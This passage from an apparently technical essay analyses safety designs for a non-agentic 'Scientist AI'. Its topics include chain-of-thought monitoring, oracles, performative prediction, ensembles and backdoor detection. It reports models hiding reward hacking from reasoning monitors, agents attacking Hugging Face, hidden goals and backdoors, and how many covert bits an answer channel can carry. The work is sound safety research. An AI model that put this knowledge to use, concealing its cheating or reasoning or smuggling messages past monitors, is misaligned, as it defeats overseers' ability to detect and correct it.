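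Coded refinement also corrects errors without anyone having to know their cause, and this benefit does not depend on preventing a learned search. If rain appears in 40% of a network's proposals when it should appear in 45%, importance weights restore the right proportion whether the bias came from chance or from a hidden goal. The weights can also be used to test the proposals for bias, provided that p(x, z) comes from a source the bias does not affect.

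This last requirement is difficult to meet. In the lawn example, the row probabilities are given. In the Scientist AI, the likelihood of the data under a theory would often come from the inference machine itself, so the code would search for whatever a neural network rates highly. Bengio and colleagues warn that such searches find "false treasures", options that are good only according to the model. The danger grows with the amount of search. If a scorer's random errors have a standard deviation of 1 bit, the highest-scoring of 1,000 equally good explanations will seem about nine times as probable as it is. Averaging over all 1,000 mostly cancels these errors, which is a strong argument for sampling explanations in proportion to their scores rather than picking the highest-scoring one. A hidden bias shared by all the scores would remain with either method.

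### Reasoning in readable text

Written reasoning has no objective that a programmer can point to, but people can read the steps, which is valuable for oversight. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, reports an experiment in which GPT-4o read the reasoning of a stronger model, o3-mini, to detect cheating on programming tasks. Monitoring the reasoning caught far more cheating than monitoring actions and outputs alone. The researchers then made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward. A little of this training made models more capable and better behaved, but with too much, they kept cheating and stopped revealing it in their reasoning.

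Google later saw a similar effect in a small training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026). The run did not contribute to any production model. The model sometimes took shortcuts that let it score well without doing the task properly. The share of these shortcuts that it did not disclose in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

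Terms associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with cheating became 26% more common in the solutions. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model took without mentioning them rose from 11 to 46. Counting only suspicious words would have suggested that the problem had more than halved. The model's mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, so the pressure on the reasoning was the likely cause.

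The same thing may happen without direct pressure on the reasoning. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes models that learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. When the researchers added a standard penalty for straying too far from the original model, the models still cheated, but their reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. A plausible explanation is that the original model would have written honest reasoning, so the penalty kept the reasoning similar even as the reward led the models to cheat.

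This kind of exposure is common. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* recounts several incidents at Anthropic, including a technical error that exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's written reasoning to the reward function during training. The error also affected two other models before anyone noticed it. The damage does not seem inevitable. OpenAI investigated a similar accident in its own training and found little sign that the reasoning had become less useful for monitoring. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with that analysis. The amount and type of pressure probably matter, but there are too few cases to say how much is safe.

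The Scientist AI's training would put some pressure on its explanations by design, because it would reward short ones, and an explanation can become shorter by leaving out a consideration that still influences the answer. The estimator receives the question as well as the explanation, so it could compute its probability without relying on the explanation. Sheffield and colleagues would count such text as readable even after training with aggressive length penalties, so a limit on opaque serial depth would not detect the problem. The designers have one advantage over Google in that their objective, which scores explanations by their probability and usefulness, does not require penalizing admissions of bad behaviour. They could also test whether the estimator uses the explanation by changing "the sprinkler works" to "the sprinkler is broken" and checking that the probability of rain rises as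 it should.

### Repeated passes in hidden vectors

A looped transformer can refine its answer without writing out its intermediate results. This is efficient because the network doesn't have to compress them into words, but it leaves no written objective or text to read. Of the three forms of refinement, looping gives a learned optimizer the most freedom because, like memory, it widens the range of algorithms that training can find.

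Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"*, reports that OpenAI used recurrent depth for part of the architecture of Astra, a leading commercial model, to reduce the computation needed for each prompt. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network called the decision potentially reckless. He noted that investigators had relied on written reasoning to piece together how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Several other experts were less worried about Astra than about competitors copying the method and extending it until no readable reasoning was left.

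OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company was committed to keeping the reasoning open to monitoring. He expected monitoring to become harder anyway, for reasons unrelated to architecture. Google's training run is some evidence for this, since the model's reasoning became less informative without any change to its layers. Still, a monitor can examine text that training has distorted, and a researcher can compare it with what the model did, whereas a hidden vector contains no text to read.

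The amount of information passed between rounds may matter more in an inference network than the number of rounds. A loop that passes on only its current estimate, to four decimal places, carries about 13 bits. A hidden state of 5,000 numbers at 16 bits each carries 80,000 bits, enough for a detailed plan. Designers could therefore allow a refining network many rounds if the scaffold deleted everything except the estimate after each one. This would suit a guess that needs repeated small corrections, such as from 0.3 towards 0.2. It would not work for a long proof, because each step would be deleted before the network could build on it, so the proof would have to be written in text or code.

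## Restricting outputs to probabilities and short answers

Users receive only a network's answer, however much it computes beforehand. An estimator that can output only a number between 0 and 1 cannot write a persuasive argument, code or instructions for a person to follow. Its output can carry only a limited amount of information, and designers can calculate that limit and reduce it.

### What fits into a percentage

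A probability rounded to a whole percentage has 101 possible values, so it carries at most log₂ 101 ≈ 6.66 bits. A thousand such answers can carry about 830 bytes, enough for roughly 140 words of plain text. They could carry 4,000 bytes if they were ordinary 32-bit numbers. In the formal definition that Bengio and colleagues gave in 2026, each released answer is a B-bit number, and the designers choose B.

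Rounding makes a forecast only slightly less accurate. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. Moving a correct forecast by d raises its average score by d². If the rounding errors are spread evenly over steps of width s, the average increase is s²/12.

| Step | Bits per answer | Average rise in Brier score |
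|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.46 | 0.00083 |
| 0.01 | 6.66 | 0.0000083 |
| 0.001 | 9.97 | 0.000000083 |

A correct forecast of 0.4545 for rain on the wet lawn has an average Brier score of 0.248. Rounding the forecast to the nearest whole percent typically worsens the score by about one part in 30,000.

Rounding to whole percentages works poorly for rare events. A dam with a 0.4% chance of failing this year would get 0%, and so would one with a 0.001% chance. Designers can avoid this by spacing the 101 values evenly in log-odds. If the values run from one in a million to 999,999 in a million, each step multiplies the odds by about 1.32. The answer still carries at most 6.66 bits.

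The capacity is an upper limit on what a network could send if its answers didn't have to be accurate. It could send much less while staying almost as accurate, and rounding removes nearly all of that. In the earlier example, twenty answers with a free choice of final digit could carry 66 bits, but those digits disappear if the scaffold rounds to whole percentages. The network could still change which way an answer rounds by shifting its estimate by up to 0.0005, but only if the estimate lies almost exactly halfway between two whole percentages. About one answer in ten is that close, so twenty answers would carry around 2 bits. Sending more would require larger errors.

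### Low-bandwidth and counterfactual oracles

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed two ways to get useful answers from a system that is as dangerous as possible. They assume the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, gets its highest reward for escaping, and could say at least one thing that would lead people to release it.

The low-bandwidth oracle chooses from a list of allowed answers, and its designers leave out any answer that might get it released. One way to make the list is to estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones. People read the answer, and the oracle's reward depends on what happens next. For example, if the oracle must choose which company's shares will do best next week, it gets a reward of 1 for naming the best performer on the list, 0 for the worst and something in between for the others. The oracle may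 still prefer to escape, but no answer on the list would let it do so.

The oracle must also maximize only the reward for its current answer. Otherwise it could assemble a dangerous message from safe pieces, as could several oracles together. Suppose people trust messages of up to 5 bits, and a question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits to answer. If they ask two oracles for 5 bits each, the pair could send a dangerous 10-bit message, unless people can check and reward the first half before they ask for the second. A single whole-number percentage already exceeds 5 bits, and a Scientist AI might answer thousands of queries a day, so its designers can't rely on the size of the channel alone.

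The counterfactual oracle can give long answers, because it gains nothing from having readers. Occasionally, at random, an automatic system hides the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure. The rest of the time, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero before anyone reads its answer. Its reward is therefore

I × S(outcome, answer),

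where I is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, and S is a scoring rule that favours honest forecasts. Only answers that nobody reads can earn anything, so the oracle does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the forecast was erased, the companies earned between 0 and 25. When it was published, a company earned 70% of its usual profit plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero for erased forecasts but not for published ones. For a company that would have earned 6, the network predicts 6. If that forecast is published, investors respond and the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The only published forecast that would have come true is 10.5.

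Training with erasures is also slow. If one answer in a hundred is erased, the oracle learns from only one question in a hundred. The erased questions also need real tests. For example, the oracle can learn whether a medical treatment works only if somebody tries the treatment without having seen the oracle's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the model that the oracle uses for planning, so people never have to give up a real answer.

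The Scientist AI's training should provide much of the same protection with fewer drawbacks. The network learns from a fixed set of records that its own answers cannot have affected, as if every answer it gives during training were erased.

### Questions without a single correct answer

If several answers to a query were equally correct, something would have to select one, which would give the predictor some influence even if it gained nothing from having it. The training objective must therefore determine a unique answer to each query. It cannot do so when a query's premise is impossible, such as that rain is falling on the lawn and the grass there is dry.

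A premise that is very unlikely leaves almost as much freedom. Suppose rain fails to wet the grass once in a million rainy mornings. The data then determine the right probability that the sprinkler ran, given rain and dry grass, say 0.3. But such mornings make up 0.00002% of the total. If training samples mornings at their natural frequency, answering 0.9 instead of 0.3 raises the average logarithmic penalty by about 0.0000002. That is roughly 1/400 of the penalty for an error of 0.01 on every wet morning, so training would hardly correct the wrong answer.

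The Scientist AI's designers therefore want a guardrail to reject queries whose premises are impossible or extremely improbable. This seems necessary, but it would block some legitimate thought experiments. Including rare situations in training queries more often than they occur could reduce the problem, though nobody can list all of them.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

Even a query with a possible premise can have two correct answers if publishing the answer changes the outcome, which is called performative prediction. Suppose a bank's customers panic when a published forecast puts the chance of a bank run above 0.5. If they panic, the chance of a run is 0.95, and if they don't, it is 0.05. Forecasts of 0.05 and 0.95 would then both be accurate. Neither is dishonest, but an output of less than 7 bits in effect determines whether the bank survives.

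A predictor that aims for the best score may not choose either accurate forecast. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give a smoother version of the bank run. Here a forecast of p leads to a run with probability

p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1) × (p − 0.6) × (p − 0.9),

so forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 come true. None of these gets the best Brier score. The best is a forecast of 1, which makes a run happen with probability 0.946 and has an average score of 0.054. Forecasting 0.1 or 0.9 scores 0.09. The predictor therefore does best by causing a likely run and overstating how likely it is.

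Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions about how people react, the highest-scoring forecast almost never matches what the forecaster believes will happen once it is published. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common. One of their results favours narrow outputs. If the influence of a yes-or-no forecast is bounded, a suitable scoring rule can bring the highest-scoring forecast as close as desired to one that comes true. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can do this.

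Training on fixed data does not directly reward an inference network for seeking a good score in this way. But *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) lists several ways the behaviour could still arise. The network might learn to search for high-scoring predictions, which would make it a learned optimizer. Developers might select among trained versions based on their real-world results. Or the network might learn from historical data and then generalise badly to a setting where its answers have an effect.

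Sometimes no forecast can be accurate. In an example from the same paper, a hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. For one type of patient, the chance is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. A forecast of 90% is far too high because it leads the hospital to give the extra care, and a forecast of 20% is far too low because the hospital then doesn't give it. A predictor that maximized its score would forecast exactly 70%. The patient would then get no extra care and have a 90% chance of dying, which is as close to the forecast as possible.

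*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* points out that someone who asks an oracle about future risks hopes to use the answer to avoid them. A rule that allowed only forecasts that come true would therefore exclude some of the most useful ones.

### Ways to remove the choice

One remedy is to ask a counterfactual question, such as how likely a bank run would be if nobody read the answer. This has a single answer, which is 0.05 if the customers stay calm without a forecast. The remedy works well for predicting rain or the properties of a molecule, which don't depend on who reads the forecast. Heitzig (2026) objects in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* that the premise becomes false as soon as somebody reads the answer. If the outcome depends on what readers believe, the answer describes a situation that no longer holds, as the company forecast of 6 did. The premise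 may also be so unlikely, given the network's information about how people use it, that the answer is poorly determined.

Fornasiere and colleagues suggest asking, separately for each possible answer q, how likely the event would be if the network output q. Each of these questions has one answer even when the original question has two. For the bank, the answer would be 0.05 for every q up to 0.5 and 0.95 for every q above it. The scaffold can then look for values of q for which the answer is q itself. This is practical because the output has few possible values. Whole percentages require 101 questions, while 32-bit answers would require over four billion.

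The network has to treat q as an intervention. If it treated q as evidence, a forecast of 0.95 might suggest that the bank was already in trouble before anyone published the forecast. Bengio and colleagues therefore require that setting an answer change only the network's beliefs about the future. They propose training this ability partly on small, deliberately created cases in which forecasts affect outcomes. Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting such counterfactuals right is still an open problem, and a network with a hidden goal could slant these answers too.

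Someone still has to choose between 0.05 and 0.95. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing in a way that ignores the consequences, for example by taking the least committal forecast about the future. If that means the forecast closest to 0.5, the rule doesn't settle the choice, because both are equally close. Bengio and colleagues let the scaffold choose by an explicit, audited rule, such as preferring the forecast with less predicted harm. Under that rule, the scaffold would publish 0.05. This gives the system a goal, but one written in code that people can read.

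When no forecast comes true, their fallback lets the scaffold choose the forecast that comes closest to the result it produces. In the hospital example, that is 70%, which misses by 20 percentage points, while anything higher misses by at least 50. The rule would select the same harmful forecast as a predictor optimized for the best score, and an audited preference for less harm would have to override it.

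Heitzig argues that a capable system could learn to exploit any rule for picking one answer. He proposes reporting a set of probabilities built by a fixed rule. The rule starts with the probability of the outcome if the oracle gave no answer. It then adds the probabilities that would result if people acted on any part of the set so far, and repeats this until nothing new appears. In the hospital example, the set starts with 0.9. Announcing 0.9 would bring the extra care, so the rule adds 0.2. Announcing 0.2 would lead back to 0.9. If seeing both numbers also leads staff either to give the extra care or not, no new probability appears and the answer is {0.2, 0.9}, which tells them much more than any single number could.

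In the bank example, the basic rule reports only 0.05 if customers stay calm without a forecast. A variant also includes every forecast that would come true, so it would report 0.95 too. Heitzig proves that a suitable set always exists, but finding it relies on the network's own estimates of how people would react. Sets can also carry more information than a single probability. An arbitrary set of whole percentages can carry up to 101 bits, though an interval can carry only about 12.3.

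### Competing forecasters

A conditional forecast gives a separate probability for each way people might respond. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) compares such forecasts to climate projections, which give future temperatures under different pollution scenarios. For the hospital, the forecast would be 90% without extra care and 20% with it, and nobody's reaction would make either number wrong.

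The forecaster can still influence which action people choose. In an older example that Hudson uses, a person wants to choose whichever of two actions is more likely to succeed. Action A succeeds with probability 0.5 and action B with probability 0.25. If the forecasts are honest, the person chooses A, and the forecaster's average logarithmic penalty is 0.693. If the forecaster gives A a probability of only 0.2, the person chooses B, and the penalty falls to 0.562 because B's outcome is more predictable. An earlier impossibility result shows that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this with a single forecaster when the person always takes the action that looks best.

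Hudson proposes using two or more forecasters and scoring each one relative to the others. The decision-maker uses the most favourable forecast for each action. If one forecaster dishonestly reports 0.2 for action A and the other honestly reports 0.5, the decision-maker still chooses A. The dishonest forecaster's average penalty is then 0.916, compared with 0.693 for the honest one. Steering the decision-maker towards a predictable action doesn't help either, because it improves both scores equally and the gains cancel out. Hudson also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of zero-sum competition works.

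In a toy test with eight actions and eight outcomes, networks trained without the competition became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate overall, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With the competition, both accuracy and results kept improving. The theory assumes all forecasters have the same information, and its guarantees are weaker for actions that nobody takes.

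This remedy poses a more basic problem for the Scientist AI, because the scores depend on what happened after people acted on the forecasts, and consequence invariance forbids training on those outcomes. Developers could instead train the forecasters in simulations or on old records of decisions that the network did not influence.

### Withholding an answer

The 2026 design also allows the scaffold to withhold a prediction. After the network estimates a probability q, the scaffold queries it for the probability of a designated harm if q is released and if it is not. If releasing q would raise the estimated log-odds of harm by at least a threshold α, the user gets the symbol "noprediction" instead.

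LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether a list of steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The network estimates a 55% chance that they would and a 30% chance that releasing the 55% figure would lead to harm, so the scaffold withholds the figure. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, releasing the figure would multiply the odds of harm by about 42.

Log-odds make the rule sensitive to rare disasters. An increase from one in a million to one in ten thousand is only about 0.01 percentage points, but it multiplies the odds by 100. Rounding to whole percentages would hide this increase, so the scaffold should use precise estimates for this check and round only the number it releases.

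A threshold for each answer does not limit the total risk. If releasing each answer multiplies the odds of a disaster by 1.1, releasing a hundred multiplies them by nearly 14,000. Bengio and colleagues therefore require a separate limit on the risk from the whole deployment. One option they mention is a risk budget, with each answer using up part of it.

They also assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice. This is reasonable for the toxin but not for a doctor who has to treat a patient tonight, and they say such cases need a separate analysis. In the hospital example, the rule would probably allow the 70% forecast. The patient gets no extra care either way, so releasing the forecast does not add to the risk.

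Refusals can also reveal information. If the scaffold released low probabilities for recipes that would fail and withheld high ones for recipes that would work, users could infer from "noprediction" which recipes to try. The scaffold could avoid this by refusing all questions about toxin recipes, whatever the estimate, but it would then refuse some harmless questions too.

### What a narrow output costs

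A percentage can evaluate an idea but holds too little information to express a new one. Specifying a protein with 300 units, each one of 20 amino acids, takes about 1,300 bits, the capacity of 195 percentages. People could in principle extract a protein design by asking about one unit at a time, but they would have to know which questions to ask. The architecture therefore also needs a generator.

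According to Bengio and colleagues, the complete Scientist AI can return the generator's statements along with the probability to help people understand it, so its output is much wider than its estimator's. A 200-word explanation is about 9,600 bits of ordinary text, more than 1,400 times the capacity of a percentage, and it could persuade or instruct its readers. Limiting the estimator's capacity therefore protects people only while they receive the number alone. A laboratory could keep the explanations for auditors and give most users just the number, but scientists often need the explanation most.

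Even a probability can do great harm if enough depends on it. Suppose officials evacuate a valley when the published chance that a dam will fail is at least 2%. The correct estimate is 1.6%, which rounds to 2%. If the network outputs 1.4%, the scaffold publishes 1% and officials don't evacuate. The network's error raises the average Brier score by only 0.000004. Rounding prevents most small errors from having any effect, but it enlarges those that cross a rounding boundary.

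Armstrong and O'Rourke consider a list of answers safe if no answer on it leads to the oracle's release. A list with only "yes" and "no" normally meets this condition, but not if the question is whether the oracle is safe enough to connect to the internet. Designers would have to keep such questions away from the oracle or make sure its answer could not settle them.

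## Comparing independently trained networks

Bengio and colleagues warn in their 2026 paper that a hidden goal may not be detectable in one network's answers. However, people can compare its answers with those of other networks in an ensemble, each trained separately. Networks that start training from different random weights should still agree wherever the data determine the answer. A hidden goal that only one training run produced should therefore show up as disagreement.

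### What independence would provide

If each of the five networks in an ensemble independently has a 0.1 chance of having a harmful objective, the probability that all five do is 0.1⁵ = 0.00001. That figure matters only if one sound network is enough to prevent harm, and some ways of combining the networks' answers require more than one.

| Networks with a harmful objective | Probability |
|---|---|
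| All five | 0.00001 |
| At least three | 0.0086 |
| At least one | 0.41 |

The ensemble is therefore much more likely than a single network to contain at least one deviant, but much less likely to contain only deviants. Even five deviants might not cooperate, since their objectives could differ.

The 0.1 is illustrative, and some researchers would choose a far lower number. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject several arguments that an advanced imitator of humans would threaten extinction, including one based on deceptive learned optimizers. Independence is the more doubtful assumption, because networks that learn from the same data may learn the same goal.

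### Rules for combining answers

In the earlier dam example, officials evacuate the valley if the chance of failure is at least 2%. Of five networks, four are honest and output 2.2%, 2.3%, 2.3% and 2.4%, while the fifth has a hidden goal.

| Fifth network's answer | Average | Median | Most cautious | Abstain if the answers span more than 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.86% | 2.3% | 2.4% | no answer |
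| 2.1% | 2.26% | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.3% |
| 60% | 13.8% | 2.3% | 60% | no answer |

Averaging the answers lets one deviant network prevent the evacuation, and the published number doesn't show that this happened. The median stays accurate unless three networks deviate, but it also hides a deviant network unless the scaffold records every answer. Taking the most cautious answer prevents the ensemble from understating a danger as long as one member is honest, but it also lets any member cause an evacuation. This method doesn't apply to questions such as whether it rained, where neither answer is safer.

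Abstaining exposes both of the large deviations in the table, but it lets any member block an answer, and there is a 41% chance that at least one of the five has a harmful reason to do so. No rule detects the answer of 2.1%, which is as close to the others as an ordinary error would be.

### Comparing the probabilities of text

Explanations are harder to compare than numbers because two honest networks will rarely write the same paragraph. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, compare the probabilities that the networks assign to a paragraph instead. Their algorithm picks one of k networks at random and has it write a candidate. Every network then calculates how likely it would have been to write the same thing. The algorithm accepts the candidate with probability

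(average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities),

where s is the number of networks that its users assume to be safe. If it rejects R candidates in a row, it abstains.

If three networks, two of them assumed safe, give a candidate probabilities of 0.010, 0.011 and 0.012, the algorithm accepts it about 95% of the time. If a deviant network gives its own candidate a probability of 0.5 and the other two give it 0.010 and 0.012, the algorithm accepts it only about 6% of the time. The algorithm works even when nobody could find anything wrong by reading the text.

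Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average for the s safest networks, however "unsafe" is defined. The deviant networks can influence each output by at most log₂(R + 1) bits, or 2.3 bits when R is 4. That is less than the 6.66 bits needed to specify a whole-number percentage from 0 to 100, but the influence adds up over many queries.

They also tested the algorithm on three sources of images. Two supplied ordinary samples from an image generator, and the third was set up to hide a fictitious credit card number in each picture. Choosing a source at random would produce a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. The algorithm produced no such pictures across 30 prompts. It abstained on 37% of prompts when it could try only one candidate, on 10% with three and on none with four.

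This case was easy because the two ordinary sources were the same model, so their probabilities were identical, while the deviant assigned a probability of 1 to its own picture and 0 to every other. Separately trained language models may overlap so little that the algorithm would nearly always abstain on long texts. Kalai and his co-authors expect more overlap for short, tightly specified answers, which suits an estimator better than a generator. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes an extension that identifies which models are unsafe to sample from on a particular task.

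### The consensus algorithm

When an ensemble abstains, somebody else has to answer. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, study a setting where somebody can. A program learns to imitate a person, the demonstrator, and may ask the demonstrator to take over at any time. It starts with a list of candidate models of the demonstrator. At each step, it does the following:

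1. It updates each model's posterior weight using the demonstrator's past actions.
2. It ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and the models above it.
3. For each possible action, it takes the lowest probability that any of the remaining models assigns.
4. It acts with those probabilities and uses whatever probability is left over to ask the demonstrator.

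Suppose one model gives a gardener a 0.7 chance of watering the lawn today, and another gives 0.5. The lowest probabilities are 0.5 for watering and 0.3 for not watering, so the program asks the gardener with the remaining probability of 0.2. If a third model has a hidden goal and predicts watering with certainty, the lowest probability of not watering falls to 0. The program then waters with probability 0.5 and asks with probability 0.5. The third model makes the program ask more often, but doesn't make it more likely to water.

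Cohen and colleagues prove three main results. If the true model of the demonstrator starts with weight w, it stays among the models in use forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. The program queries the demonstrator less and less often over time. Finally, an event that would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge remains unlikely with the program in charge, although the bound is much looser.

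In the toy example, the program imitates a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, using 531,441 candidate models. Over 20 runs, it asked for help an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps, or on about 4% of the clients' requests, and no client quit. The theorem does not guarantee results this good. If the models start with equal weights, it limits the sum of the cubes of the asking probabilities to about 2 × 10⁵⁰, but over 32,768 steps that sum cannot exceed 32,768 anyway.

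All three results assume that the true model of the demonstrator is on the list. Cohen's *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021) applies them to learned optimizers and argues that a program can avoid corrupted predictions by asking for help when plausible models disagree. One commenter objected that, in the worst case, a different wrong model disagrees on each decision, so the number of questions grows in proportion to 1/w. For a model as detailed as a human brain, w could be extremely small. Cohen answered that most wrong models would fail early and in large groups.

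Another commenter sketched a more efficient algorithm for a simplified setting. If malign models have a total prior weight of ε and the true model has at least δ, the algorithm needs roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ questions, or about 110 when ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.00001. Nobody knows the real ratio of ε to δ, and the first commenter thought it might well exceed 2¹⁰⁰.

### From candidate models to trained networks

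Abram Demski's *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021) considers the same algorithm with neural networks as the candidates. Developers would repeat a training run 100 times with different starting weights and settings, and require the resulting networks to agree. If one network is benign and always at least as accurate as the rest, malign networks can only agree with it or prevent an answer by disagreeing.

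Demski objects that no realistic network is always the most accurate. A malign competitor will sometimes make a luckier guess, and a system that discards members for their mistakes could then discard the benign one. Cohen et al.'s theorem addresses such bad luck by making α small, but a smaller α means keeping more models and asking more questions. Even then, the theorem requires a perfectly accurate model to be on the list.

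Demski's main objection is that malign networks would influence when the system asks for help. They could force a question when the person on duty is tired, or when a self-driving car has to swerve. An ensemble of frozen, stateless estimators has the same weakness, since a member could disagree whenever a delay would do the most damage. The ensemble would also never learn from people's answers, so its abstentions would not become rarer as they do in the theorem. Developers could discard unreliable members between training runs, but under consequence invariance they could not choose among members by the results of their deployed answers.

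### Uncertainty about the world and errors in the network

The networks in an ensemble can agree even when the theories in a posterior disagree. After one wet morning, five sound networks would all give rain a probability of 0.625, even though one sprinkler theory implies 0.4545 and the other implies 1. Their agreement is evidence that they have done the calculation correctly, not that the data are enough to tell which theory is correct.

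*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) addresses the uncertainty that remains when several theories fit the available data equally well and one of them is correct, but it isn't known which. Averaging their predictions could underestimate the harm if the other theories predict less of it. The highest estimate of harm can't be lower than the correct one, so it is a safe upper limit.

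Real theories are not equally plausible, so the researchers take the highest estimate only among theories that pass the weight test in step 2 of the consensus algorithm. If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true chance of harm never exceeds this highest estimate, at any time or for any action. Suppose three theories remain:

| Theory | Posterior weight | Chance that an action causes harm |
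|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1% |
| B | 0.0999 | 2% |
| C | 0.0001 | 50% |

The average is about 0.3%. Lowering α from 0.0005 to 0.00005 lets theory C pass the test, which raises the bound from 2% to 50%. The designers have to choose α without knowing the prior weight of the true theory, so they can't be sure which bound to trust.

The 2024 paper includes an experiment with a simulated ten-armed gambling machine that explodes if a reward is too high. When α was close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every action, which prevented most explosions but also most rewards. When α was close to 1, it blocked little and the machine often exploded. At values in between, it performed about as well as a guardrail that used the plain average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio lists avoiding such excessive caution among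 the open problems.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a published criticism, focuses on the requirement that the true theory be among the candidates. Checking this would require showing that the system's model of the world is adequate wherever harm is possible, which is the problem the bound was supposed to solve. The criticism is right that this leaves no guarantee for open-ended use, but it goes too far in claiming that nothing useful remains if the requirement fails. Bengio and colleagues note that when observations are independent and come from a fixed source, the posterior concentrates on the theories closest to the truth. Those theories will often be useful, though even the closest theory overall could be badly wrong about a rare disaster.

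The bound also assumes exact posteriors, but the Scientist AI would estimate them with a neural network. A network with a hidden goal could exclude theory C from the calculation by giving it too little weight. Several networks could each calculate the bound, and the scaffold could use the highest result. This would protect against both an unlikely theory that turns out to be true and a single dishonest network, but it would be more cautious than either measure alone.

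### Equally accurate networks that behave differently

An ensemble can reveal a difference between its members only on inputs where their outputs differ. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, showed how easily ordinary tests can miss such a difference. They trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies began with the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of a small final layer and the order of the training examples.

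On new examples of the kind used in training, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on examples with the subject and object swapped, such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies that the lawyer visited the doctor. Many copies had apparently learned to answer yes whenever the two sentences used the same words, which usually works on the training data.

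In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records. They call a training process underspecified if it can return many networks that score equally well on held-out data. Choices as arbitrary as the random seed then determine how the network behaves on other kinds of data. They recommend stress tests, which use specially designed inputs to check for a particular behaviour.

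Later work suggests that these differences can be systematic. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a finding that BERT copies relying on word overlap and those using grammar lie in separate regions of low training loss. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports on 1,000 training runs each for a smaller and a larger version of BERT. After removing the noise from a limited test set, it estimates that the standard deviation of the error rate between runs was 0.21 percentage points for the smaller version and 2.08 for the larger.

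These results are encouraging in that they show separate runs can learn different rules and comparing answers can reveal them. But the BERT copies differed obviously only on sentences that the researchers had designed to expose a shortcut they already suspected, and a hidden goal would be harder to anticipate.

### Tests with a planted deviant

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have planted a goal in one network and tested whether disagreements between its answers and those of other networks would reveal the goal. The credit card test comes fairly close, but its deviant followed a fixed procedure for hiding a message and had no goal of its own.

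The closest test with trained networks concerns backdoors, which make a network misbehave when its input contains a secret trigger. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) describes a check for customers who pay cloud companies to train a network. The customer has several companies run the same short stretch of training from the same starting weights, then compares how each company changed the weights. Honest companies make similar changes, but a company that inserts a backdoor has to teach the network something extra, which makes its changes different. In a test where half the companies each inserted a different backdoor, the method identified 99.6% of them.

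This success does not carry over directly to comparing answers. A network with a backdoor normally answers like the others until someone includes the trigger, so an auditor could ask thousands of questions without seeing a difference. Jia and colleagues avoided this problem by examining changes in the networks themselves, and they kept each stretch of training short so that honest runs would not drift apart. But networks trained from different random starts have very different weights even when all of them are sound. Their method also detects departures from the agreed training, whereas a goal that arises by accident would form during training that was carried out correctly.

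*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) describes an authority that trains its own pool of clean and deliberately poisoned models to help it judge a company's model. One of the paper's pools contains 180 models. Developers of an inference network could build a similar pool with planted goals, but they would have to guess what an accidental goal looks like.

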